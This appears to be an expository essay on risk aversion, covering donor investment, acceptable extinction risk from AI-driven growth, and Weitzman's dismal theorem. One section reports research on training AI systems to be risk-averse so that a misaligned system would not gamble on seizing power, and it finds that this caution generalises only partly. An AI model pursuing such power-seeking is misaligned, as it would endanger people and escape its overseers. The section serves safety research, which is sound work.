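In 2023 the economist Philip Trammell argued that the case for donors' risk tolerance was weaker than many of them thought. He imagined a billionaire whose ideal portfolio is 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds, and who divides his money among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow that plan, the last one should follow it too. It would be a mistake for her to put everything into shares just because she manages only a thousandth of the money.

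The donors' ideal joint portfolio depends on how quickly the value of their total spending levels off. In a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, the share of wealth to hold in stocks is

(average return − safe return)/(η × variance of returns),

where η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Trammell used an average return of 6 per cent, a safe return of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 14 per cent, so the answer is about 2.55/η. The table applies this formula and the earlier coin tosses to three values of η. An answer above 100 per cent means borrowing to buy shares.

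| η | Cost of one donor's own toss | Certainty equivalent if all 1,000 share a toss | Share of wealth in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.00005 | 949 | 671% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 866 | 255% |
| 4.25 | 0.0005 | 614 | 60% |

The risk in one donor's independent toss barely reduces its value in any row, so she hardly needs to know η, but η matters a great deal for a shared bet.

Trammell found no good reason to assume logarithmic utility by default in philanthropy. Some investors recommend acting as if utility were logarithmic because this will probably make them richer in the long run than any other strategy. He replied that it may also leave them much worse off in unlikely cases, which count towards expected utility. He also rejected the argument that donors can risk losing everything because the world would carry on without their help. If the stock market became worthless, other funders would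 lose their money too, and more people would need help.

He did accept that donors who support many causes have a reason to be bolder. With little money, they help only the worst-funded cause. With more, they can add other causes instead of putting it all into one, so value levels off more slowly. In a model where all the causes are equally important and their existing funding rises linearly from the worst-funded to the best-funded, this halves η.

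On the other hand, Trammell argued that a community of donors should hold more of its present wealth in bonds because its future income is uncertain. Advocates of risk had compared such a community to a young worker, who can put her savings in shares because decades of steady wages lie ahead. But the community's income is less steady, since causes go in and out of fashion and future donors will have less to give if markets fall. On balance, he guessed that donors should invest only slightly more boldly than individuals investing for themselves.

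One critic replied that Trammell's own list of considerations favoured more risk, because donors can always help another person instead of giving more to the same one. The critic also expected share prices to be less closely tied to a donor's opportunities than to an ordinary investor's welfare. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, estimated that η was about 0.38 for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends most highly, meaning that raising annual spending by 10 per cent lowered the good that an extra dollar does by about 3.8 per cent.

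Trammell objected that this figure describes what happens if those charities get more money and nothing else changes. In a slump, governments and other donors also spend less, and poor families may have less to live on, so an extra dollar could become more valuable than the figure implies. The staff member doubted that this happens much from year to year. Subsistence farming, which doesn't depend on share prices, provides about half of the calories in rural Africa. He agreed that the connection was probably stronger over decades, but a fund that spends 7 per cent of its assets a year will spend three-quarters of what it now holds within twenty years.

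I find this reply convincing for donors who will spend their money soon, but I think Trammell's objection is stronger for funds meant to last for generations. Neither Trammell nor the member of staff would take the table's 671 per cent as investment advice. The member of staff said he didn't trust such models to set the level of risk, and Trammell noted that Merton's model leaves out sudden crashes and the cost to charities of shrinking and growing again.

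### When a few bets fund a whole movement

A donor who starts a company faces risks specific to that company, such as a product that nobody wants, as well as the risk of a general slump. Trammell agreed with Shulman that a small donor should be unusually willing to accept the company-specific risks. But new technology companies tend to suffer more than others when markets fall, so a cause becomes more exposed to a slump if many of its donors start such companies. Trammell therefore advised the cause's other donors to invest especially cautiously.

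Trammell's main example was effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and relied heavily on a few technology fortunes. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed amid fraud. Cryptocurrencies crashed the same year, and Meta and Asana, the technology companies behind another of the movement's fortunes, lost most of their value. Even leaving the fraud aside, Trammell thought these losses were not entirely a coincidence.

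A single large donor can create the same problem without any correlation. Suppose one founder holds 500 of the 1,000 units in the logarithmic example and stakes half of his money on a fair coin. The total becomes 1,250 or 750, and the cost is about 32 units. If 500 donors with one unit each staked half a unit on separate coins, the cost would be only 0.06 units, so the founder can't justify his bet by comparing himself with small donors. The donors who hold the other 500 units could reduce the cost of his bet to about 11 units by making investments that gain 100 units when he loses and lose 100 when he wins.

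People who share a goal can also avoid creating such risks. Tomasik imagines two altruists choosing startups to join. Each startup has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding, which would bring each altruist who works there $10 million. Their expected total is $600,000 whether they join the same startup or different ones. Joining the same one gives them a 3 per cent chance of getting $20 million between them, while joining different ones that succeed or fail independently gives them a 5.9 per cent chance of getting at least $10 million. If the first $10 million would do most of the good, they should work at different startups, unless they work together exceptionally well.

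## How much curvature does it take to refuse a large gain with a risk of ruin?

Donors can spread their money over many independent bets, but a technology that might kill everyone is a single bet shared by all of humanity. Whether to take it depends on how likely the disaster is, how much the technology would improve life if the disaster didn't happen, and how quickly the value of further improvements shrinks. Economists who study such choices call the value function "utility" and write u(c) for the utility of a year in which someone consumes an amount c.

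### Two measures of curvature

Economists call the Arrow–Pratt ratio, −u″(c)/u′(c), absolute risk aversion, and multiply it by c to get relative risk aversion.

The absolute measure determines how much someone would pay to avoid a small gamble over a fixed number of dollars, while the relative measure determines what share of her consumption she would pay to avoid a small gamble over a fixed share of it. If a woman consumes $40,000 a year and has a relative risk aversion of 2, she would pay about $400, or 1 per cent of her consumption, to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent of it. If she consumed $400,000 with the same relative risk aversion, she would still pay about 1 per cent to avoid a 10 per cent gamble, but she would pay only about $40 to avoid the original gamble of gaining or losing $4,000.

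Two standard families of functions each keep one of the measures constant. Under constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA,

u(c) = 1 − e^(−αc),

where α is the absolute risk aversion at every level of consumption. Under constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1,

where γ is the relative risk aversion at every level. The constant ū makes no difference to gambles over consumption alone. It matters when people may die, because it determines how good life is compared with death.

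A CARA function always has an upper bound, but a CRRA function has one only if γ is above 1. In that case the term containing c is negative and rises towards zero as people get richer, so utility approaches ū but never passes it.

### The largest acceptable risk of extinction

Suppose a new technology would multiply everyone's consumption by k, but has a probability p of killing everyone. To compare the two outcomes, we need to know how much life is worth in terms of consumption. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that a year of life in the United States in 2019 was worth roughly five times annual consumption per person.

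Choose units so that consumption today is 1 and utility at that point rises by 1 per unit of consumption. Life at today's consumption then has a utility of 5, and extinction has a utility of 0. If the technology would raise utility by g, society should accept it when

(1 − p)(5 + g) > 5,

so the largest acceptable risk is

p = g/(5 + g).

The gain g is k − 1 if utility is linear, log k if it is logarithmic, 1 − 1/k if γ = 2, and ½(1 − 1/k²) if γ = 3.

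| Rise in consumption | Linear, γ = 0 | Logarithmic, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 17% | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Tenfold | 64% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| Hundredfold | 95% | 48% | 17% | 9% |
| Without limit | 100% | 100% | 17% | 9% |

Curvature hardly matters for small gains. A 1 per cent rise in consumption justifies a risk of about 0.2 per cent in every column, because 1 per cent of consumption is worth a five-hundredth of a life. Curvature matters more as the gain grows. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a large enough gain, but someone with γ = 3 would accept hardly more risk for infinite wealth than for a tenfold rise.

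If γ is above 1, the acceptable risk never exceeds 1/(1 + 5(γ − 1)). For a society to be right to refuse every gain, however large, γ must be at least 4.8 if the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, and about 21 if it is 1 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe estimates of 2 or less as standard in macroeconomics. By this formula, a γ of 2 justifies refusing every gain at a risk of 1 in 5, but not at a risk of 1 in 100.

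Knowing the curvature at today's consumption isn't enough, either. A suitably scaled CARA function can match the γ = 2 function's value, slope and curvature at c = 1, but its limit is 9 per cent instead of 17 because it levels off sooner. The answer depends on the utility of lives much richer than any economists have observed.

### Jones's dilemma

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for the economic growth that artificial intelligence might bring. In its first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk occur immediately, and that survivors' consumption then stays constant for ever.

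Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but causes an expected loss of life worth δ × v(c), so society should continue until v(c) reaches 0.1/δ. Jones puts v at 6 today, since Americans consume about $40,000 a year and a year of life is worth about $250,000.

If δ is 1 per cent, v has to rise from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, and a rise of 57 per cent is enough.

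| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society shouldn't use AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones admits that he made up both values of δ. The best policy changes from forty years of AI to none between those two values, so someone with logarithmic utility would need to know the risk much more precisely than anyone does to act on this model.

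The model also implies that how much risk people should accept depends on their wealth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. She would want to use AI even at a risk of 2 per cent a year, until her consumption had risen by about 70 per cent. Jones observes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards.

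### Ordinary growth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction and then permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which society should adopt AI.

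| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If deaths stay the same, the figures for γ = 2 and 3 are much lower than those from the simple formula. With life worth 6, that formula would allow risks of 14 and 8 per cent for infinite consumption, but Jones finds 7.1 and 2.6. The reason is that people will get richer without AI, only more slowly, so AI mostly brings forward gains that would have come anyway. In the model, this multiplies the acceptable risk by

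1/(1 + (γ − 1) × g₀/r),

where g₀ is ordinary growth and r is the rate at which future utility loses weight, through discounting and deaths together. Both are 2 per cent here, so the multiplier is a half for γ = 2 and a third for γ = 3. With these figures, society should refuse infinite consumption at a 1 per cent risk if γ is above about 4.5. If living standards would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, γ would have to be above 17.5.

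A more patient society should be more cautious. When Jones lowers r to 0.55 per cent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 per cent with γ = 2 and to 0.9 per cent with γ = 3. This risk approaches zero as r does. Ordinary growth would make people rich for most of a long future, and the gamble puts that whole future at risk to make them rich sooner.

Longer lives reverse this caution, because further years of good life, unlike further dollars, don't add less utility than the ones before. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". Halving the death rate lowers r from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes a steady stream of utility worth a third more. That alone justifies a 25 per cent risk of extinction, with no rise in consumption, and it accounts for most of the 26.5 per cent in the bottom row.

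A more patient society then accepts more risk. Halving deaths lowers r from 0.55 per cent to 0.05 per cent, which makes the future eleven times as valuable and raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, even for γ = 3. This result depends largely on assuming that medicine would never improve without AI. Ignoring changes in consumption, if doctors would halve the death rate in fifty years without AI, the acceptable risk falls from 91 per cent to about 22 per cent, which is still high.

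Part of the benefit also comes from counting more people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a permanently faster-growing population. In another example, he fixes the number of births, so doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Those people should accept less risk than his table shows.

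His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that companies will develop AI and asks instead how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In his central case, γ is 2, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP, even if future generations count for nothing. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best amount averages about 8 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the cases, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

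In slides for a talk on that paper, Jones summed up his earlier result as an acceptable risk of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. That limit agrees with the 2023 figure for γ = 3 but is stricter than the 4.9 per cent for γ = 2.

### How concave utility can favour faster growth

People with sharply concave utility gain little from further growth, which seems to be a reason to slow down when growth is dangerous. Curvature also affects how much they will give up for safety. With γ = 2 and life worth 5 today, v(c) is 6c − 1. Society should permanently give up 1 per cent of its consumption if doing so lowers a one-off risk of extinction by at least 0.2 percentage points. A society ten times as rich should give up the same percentage for a reduction of only 0.017 points, because it would lose little utility from consuming less and each year of life is worth far more to it in money.

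Trammell and Aschenbrenner build this into a model of growth. The level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and it rises steadily. A planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The yearly risk of extinction is

δ = δ₀ × A^a × x^b,

where δ₀ is a constant, a is positive, and b is greater than both a and 1. If x stays the same, new technology makes the world more dangerous. But because b is greater than a, a society that holds its consumption steady and devotes all further gains to safety can make the world less dangerous.

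At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so risk rises with technology. Later she gives up a growing fraction. If γ is above 1, risk then falls quickly enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with models in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

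If γ is 1 or less, extinction is eventually certain, even under the best policy. A small percentage cut in consumption, c, lowers utility by an amount proportional to c^(1−γ), and the planner weighs this loss against the yearly risk multiplied by the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the loss shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches an upper limit, so the planner keeps buying safety until the yearly risk also shrinks towards zero. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a 1 per cent cut always lowers utility by the same amount, while the value of the future grows roughly in proportion to time. The yearly risk then falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years that have passed, and the sum of such risks grows without limit.

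Faster growth helps because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage lasts ten years and has a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, passing through it twice as fast reduces the total risk from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Society also gets sooner to the stage at which it spends heavily on safety. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner a reason to be more careful now.

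In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, and the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and keeps rising for about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, even though it makes the next few years more dangerous.

This model differs from Jones's mainly in what happens if society stands still. In his models, a society that rejects AI faces no risk of extinction, whereas here a society that stops developing technology and makes no new sacrifices for safety faces today's yearly risk for ever. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the society has an even chance of extinction within about 700 years. Concave utility makes a society unwilling to add risk for the sake of consumption, but it isn't a reason to slow down if that would prolong the risk.

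Risk might come from developing technologies rather than from having them, as in Jones's work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider this case, letting the yearly risk depend on the speed of development raised to a power z. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology and multiplies the yearly risk by 2^z, so the total risk stays the same if z is 1 and doubles if z is 2. Stopping altogether is then the safest policy, because humanity never faces the later dangers.

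The planner's response makes speed less dangerous in this case too, because she spends more on safety when development is faster. Once she has begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever z is below 1 + b/(γ − 1). If b is 2, that limit is 5 for γ = 1.5 but only 2 for γ = 3, so more curvature makes speed more likely to add to risk. With a high γ, each remaining unit of consumption quickly becomes more valuable as the planner cuts consumption, so she makes only a small further cut when development speeds up. The calculation assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage to catch pandemics early, but not for equipment that every laboratory needs.

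The argument for speed is weakest when one technology advances ahead of the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and faster growth in dangerous technologies reduces the chance of survival to zero. Speeding up AI alone could have this effect if researchers and governments don't learn to control it any faster. The model also assumes that governments choose the best safety policy, at least eventually. If they keep spending far too little on safety, growth may not bring the safety that makes it worthwhile. Even in the model, concave utility supports strict rules for dangerous technologies, because those rules make the risk fall.

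### Small stakes and vast ones

The same value function can be almost linear for everyday gambles and still imply extreme caution about vast ones. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) rely on this when they propose training AI systems to value each further dollar less than the last, so that a system with harmful goals would rather cooperate for a modest payment than gamble on seizing power.

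One of Thornley and MacAskill's examples is a CARA function with α = 0.000001 per dollar. A system with this function is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a coin toss for $2,001, so it gives up about 50 cents of expected value to avoid the risk. But a coin toss for all the wealth in the universe is worth only about $693,000 to it. They calculate that it would give up a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe for a 51 per cent chance of about $3.94 million. Its absolute risk aversion is constant at α, so its relative risk aversion is α times its wealth, which rises from 0.001 at $1,000 to 4 at $4 million.

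A developer who tested such a system only with small gambles could therefore hardly tell it from a risk-neutral one. A larger α makes the caution visible at small stakes, but the system still has to apply it at stakes too large to use in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, would do so by training it on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then giving it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes.

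Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of those choices. Training on worked examples raised the rate to about 70 per cent, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52 per cent, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over in part, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. That seems right, since a system that still gambles in three cases out of ten offers little protection when a single gamble could be catastrophic.

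Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to behave as if they always had a written description of a risk-averse character in front of them. When the format of the choices changed, for example when words such as "likely" replaced numerical probabilities, two of the models kept their caution better than models trained directly on gambles. The other two did no better, and one of these became too cautious, refusing gambles that the target function favours. All four also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

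## What does deep uncertainty add for someone who still maximises expected value?

Nobody knows the risk of extinction from a new technology to within a percentage point, and for many policies people can't agree on even rough odds. A consequentialist can still maximise expected value by weighting each probability distribution she finds plausible, averaging them, and acting on the result. Her ignorance then affects her choices only through that average.

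Deep uncertainty sometimes has no effect. Suppose the liberal can leave society at 3 or toss a bent coin that moves it to 0 or 6. She thinks the chance of moving to 0 is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent. The toss is worth 71.2 if the chance is 20 per cent and 92.8 if it is 80 per cent. These average 82, the same as for a fair coin.

Not knowing how large the errors will be does lower a reform's expected value for her. A reform aimed at 0 with an error of standard deviation s has an expected value of 100 − s², so with s = 3 its expected value is 91, the same as the status quo. Now suppose she thinks s is equally likely to be 1 or 5. Her average estimate of s is still 3, but the variance is now 13, the average of 1 and 25, so the reform's expected value falls to 87 and she refuses it.

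In general, the average of s² equals the square of the average s plus the variance of s, here 9 + 4. Treating her middle guess as certain leaves out the extra 4. If she had instead thought the variance equally likely to be 1 or 17, it would have averaged 9, and using her middle guess would have left out nothing.

Her extra caution comes from the curvature of V, because the doubt only widens her forecast. The village council with the convex function x²/100 gains from the same doubt. It values a harvest that averages 50 sacks at 25.13 if s is equally likely to be 1 or 5, compared with 25.09 if s is 3.

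### Merging rival forecasts

Choosing the weights is harder than computing the average. Heal and Millner warn against simply combining the published distributions for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), because the models behind them share data and physical principles and so don't provide independent evidence. A forecaster can weight election pollsters by their past records, but models that predict the economic damage from several degrees of warming have almost no record to use. Heal and Millner conclude that combining such evidence into one distribution "invariably does violence to the available data".

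How estimates are merged can matter as much as the evidence. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, averaged the 95th-percentile values from 22 studies of climate sensitivity. After allowing for further feedbacks, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent and above 20°C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

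Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that averaging the upper limits is right only if all the studies use the same data. He imagines estimating a quantity from one sample of 10 observations and another of 10,000. Averaging the two upper limits gives a limit about 18 times as high as pooling the observations does. The climate studies fall somewhere between using the same data and being independent.

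### Learning from a short record

An agent who has to learn the spread from experience gets a forecast with fat tails. This means that the probability of an extreme error falls much more slowly as the error grows than it would under a bell curve, often as a power of the error's size.

Suppose the liberal starts with no idea how far reforms miss, and then sees three reforms. She knows that errors average zero and follow a bell curve, but not how wide the curve is. Her forecast averages bell curves of every width, with more weight on those that better fit the three errors, and the result is a Student-t distribution. The table compares it with the bell curve she would use if she were sure that the typical error in her sample was the true one.

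| Size of error, compared with the typical error seen | Spread known | Spread learned from three reforms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 times | 1 in 22 | 1 in 7 |
| At least 4 times | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 36 |
| At least 8 times | 1 in 800 trillion | 1 in 245 |

If the typical error in her record is 2 and the record contains n reforms, the variance of her forecast is 4n/(n − 2). With ten reforms the variance is 5, so a reform aimed at her ideal is worth 95. With four it is 8, and the reform is worth 92, which is still better than the status quo. With three it is 12, and the reform is worth 88, so she should refuse it. With two the variance is infinite, and so is her expected loss from any reform.

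The liberal can solve this problem by observing a few more reforms. In Weitzman's result, the value function falls so steeply near the bottom that no finite record of observations is long enough to solve it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and compares it with C, consumption in about two centuries, net of climate damage. He works with Y, the logarithm of C, so today's level corresponds to Y = 0 and each fall of 1 in Y divides consumption by about 2.7. Y equals a known average plus the product of a random shock and an unknown scale s, which he loosely interprets as the sensitivity of human welfare to greenhouse gases.

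The agent has n observations of Y and a prior distribution for s that falls as a power of s. The prior takes this form so that it does not depend on the units of measurement. The agent updates on the observations and averages over s, as the liberal did. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the resulting forecast for Y is a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of Y. Other shapes of shock distribution also give forecasts with this kind of tail.

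Under constant relative risk aversion γ, an extra unit of consumption adds C^(−γ) to utility, which equals e^(−γY). As Y falls, this rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power. The exponential rise eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so expected marginal utility is infinite. Taken literally, this means the agent would give up any amount today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. The result holds for any γ that stays above zero as consumption falls. Expected utility itself falls without limit because of the lower tail only if γ is above 1. Below 1, utility has a floor, and at 1, where utility is logarithmic, it falls too slowly.

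With γ = 2, the loss from low consumption is 1/C. Suppose Y is centred on today's level and typical errors in it are 1. Multiplying the loss at each level of Y by its probability shows how much that level contributes to the expected loss. With n observations, the contributions shrink as Y falls from −1 to −n, then grow without limit below −n. More observations lower this turning point but never remove it. It is at 5 per cent of today's consumption with three observations, about one part in 22,000 with ten, and a level too low to buy a grain of rice with a hundred.

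Since people die well before that, Weitzman adds a level of consumption D at which life ends, and sets the utility of death at zero. He derives D from λ, the value of avoiding death in units of present consumption. If γ is 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). With D included, all expected values are finite, but they grow without limit as λ increases, however many observations the agent has. He named this result the dismal theorem.

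How much it matters in practice depends on λ. Weitzman calculates that with λ = 1,000, people should give up 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ = 100, roughly the value of a whole statistical life in years of consumption, the formula gives 33 per cent. With λ = 5, the value of a single year of life in the extinction gambles above, also in years of consumption, it gives 2.4 per cent. Weitzman considers values well above 100, such as 1,000, because a civilisation may be worth much more than its members' lives, but he says he is highly unsure how large λ should be.

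People often seem more averse to unknown probabilities than to known ones, and some theorists add a separate "ambiguity aversion" to explain or justify this. Weitzman suggests that ambiguity aversion may be unnecessary where a disaster has no clear limit, because someone who maximises expected utility would already fear an unknown spread. In the terms used here, that fear would be derived caution.

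### Does an infinite loss justify caution?

If every available policy leaves the tail of the loss distribution fat enough, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, and expected utility gives no reason to prefer the careful ones. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, considers ignoring outcomes beyond some cut-off, finding the best policy, and then moving the cut-off further out. If the best policy converges at all as the cut-off moves, it converges to spending everything on prevention, which would leave people to starve.

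Other critics point out that infinite marginal utility need not imply an enormous sacrifice. Suppose future consumption will be 1, apart from a 1 per cent chance that it will be zero, and people can store some of today's consumption safely. With γ = 2, the first tiny amount they store has infinite marginal value, but they do best by storing only about 13 per cent. If the chance of ruin is one in a million, the best amount falls to 0.6 per cent. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, since some climate catastrophes could happen under a wide range of policies.

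Nordhaus objects to the value function itself, because if ruin is infinitely bad, society should be willing to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit. He finds this unrealistic and prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. With λ = 1,000, for instance, a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction would justify giving up only about one ten-millionth of consumption. Millner also considers this the objection that succeeds. He shows that a more flexible family of utility functions keeps expected utility finite even with fat tails, but adds that someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is.

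That decision can depend on very few people. Suppose half the population assigns a collapse a loss of 2, a quarter assigns it 4, an eighth assigns it 8, and so on. Each group then adds 1 to the average loss, however small the group. Nobody's loss is infinite, but the average grows without limit as more groups are added. Millner proves that social welfare can behave like this even if every individual's utility is bounded.

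The tail is equally open to dispute. Nordhaus argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. In his simpler 2010 version, the probability density of consumption c falls in proportion to c^k as c approaches zero. Expected utility is then finite if γ is below k + 2, so a fat tail alone is not enough to make it infinite. (Weitzman's tail is fatter because it falls as a power of the logarithm of consumption.) Nordhaus concludes from declines in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 that γ would have to be at least about 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite. But his data describe countries that collapsed while the rest of the world carried on, so they are weak evidence about a global collapse.

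Evidence from climate economics is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates how fat the tails are in three widely used models of climate and the economy. Two don't support the theorem, and the third supports it at low discount rates. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues find that under power utility, the family Weitzman uses, the results of a climate-economy model can depend heavily on which tail the modeller assumes.

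Physics might also limit the tail. Millner shows that in a simple model, temperature at any given date has an upper bound, even if eventual warming does not. However, this doesn't limit the damage those temperatures could cause. He points out that the usual damage formulas leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can reach zero, any chance of that makes expected utility minus infinity when γ is 1 or more, even without fat tails.

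Weitzman (2011) answered that he cared more about the basic ideas than about technical details. He had already given a good reply to proposals for a cut-off in the 2009 paper. Suppose γ = 2 and Y follows a bell curve centred on today's consumption. The average of 1/C is then e^(s²/2), which is 90 if s is 3. If s is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the average is about 134,000. Nothing here is infinite, because s has a firm upper limit, but the answer depends almost entirely on where that limit is. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how careful people should be, but it does show that someone with a steep enough value function can't leave out the tail merely because its probability is small and uncertain.

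### The same problem at the top

Fat tails can also make an agent reckless. Suppose value is linear in the number of good star systems that a project creates, and the chance of creating more than x systems is 1/x, for any x above 1. If the agent treats any outcome above a million systems as a million, the project is worth about 15 systems. If she raises the limit to 10²², it is worth about 52. With no limit, its expected value is infinite, and she should choose it over any guaranteed finite number of systems. With a logarithmic value function, the same project would be worth only as much as a guaranteed 2.7 systems.

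If Weitzman's forecast is symmetrical, like the Student-t distribution, it has a fat upper tail too. With γ below 1, utility has a floor but rises without limit as people get richer, so expected utility is plus infinity instead of minus infinity. Two economists who agree on every probability could reach opposite conclusions if one sets γ at 0.9 and the other at 1.1.

Millner traces the general point to the mathematician Karl Menger, who showed in 1934 that every unbounded utility function fails to give a finite expected value for some gambles. Someone who wants to rank all possible gambles by expected value therefore needs a utility function with upper and lower limits. These limits keep her expected values finite, but if outcomes near them are likely enough to matter, her choices will depend on exactly where she set the limits.

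### When the agent is unsure of the value function

The agent may also be unsure how quickly value levels off. She can give each candidate value function a probability and average them, as she did with the forecasts. An average of concave functions is still concave, but at the extremes it can behave very differently from the function she considers most likely.

In the extinction gambles above, a society with γ = 3 should never accept a risk above about 9 per cent, however rich the technology would make it. If people are instead 90 per cent sure that γ is 3 and give a 10 per cent chance to logarithmic utility, they should accept a risk of up to 15 per cent for a hundredfold rise in consumption and 27 per cent for a millionfold rise. With large enough gains, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction. The γ = 3 function has almost stopped rising at such high consumption, so nearly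 all the further gain in expected utility comes from the logarithm.

When consumption is very low, the more sharply curved function has more influence. If consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level, logarithmic utility falls by 4.6 and the γ = 3 function falls by about 5,000. Even if someone gave the γ = 3 function only a 10 per cent chance of being right, it would account for almost all of their expected loss. Doubt about γ can therefore make people more cautious about risks of poverty, and more willing to gamble for great wealth, than their best guess would.

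These functions are easy to average because both give life today a value of 5 and an extra unit of consumption today a value of 1. Theories about the value of a whole civilisation may have no such values in common. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of the bounded function from earlier, V(r) = r/(r + 0.25) for r good star systems, and gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that value is linear in r. She can choose one good star system for certain, or a gamble between 10²² good systems and extinction. On the bounded view alone, the gamble is better only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent.

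What she should do depends on how valuable the linear view makes the best future, compared with the bounded view's 1.

| Value of 10²² good systems on the linear view | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 8 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

In the top row, the best future has the same value on both views, and the linear view has little effect on her choice. In the bottom row, one good system is worth 0.8 on both views. The best future is then so valuable on the linear view that a 1 per cent chance of that view being right is enough to determine her choice. For smaller stakes on the same scale, such as a coin toss between nothing and three systems, she would still follow the bounded view.

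Neither scale is obviously correct. One could defend the bottom row by saying that the views agree about ordinary lives and differ only about vast numbers of them, or the top row by saying that each view should have an equal range, so that no view gets more influence because its numbers are bigger. Armstrong's proposal to rescale curves before averaging them raised the same difficulty. An agent who hasn't chosen a scale can't claim that maximising expected value requires her to gamble or to be careful.

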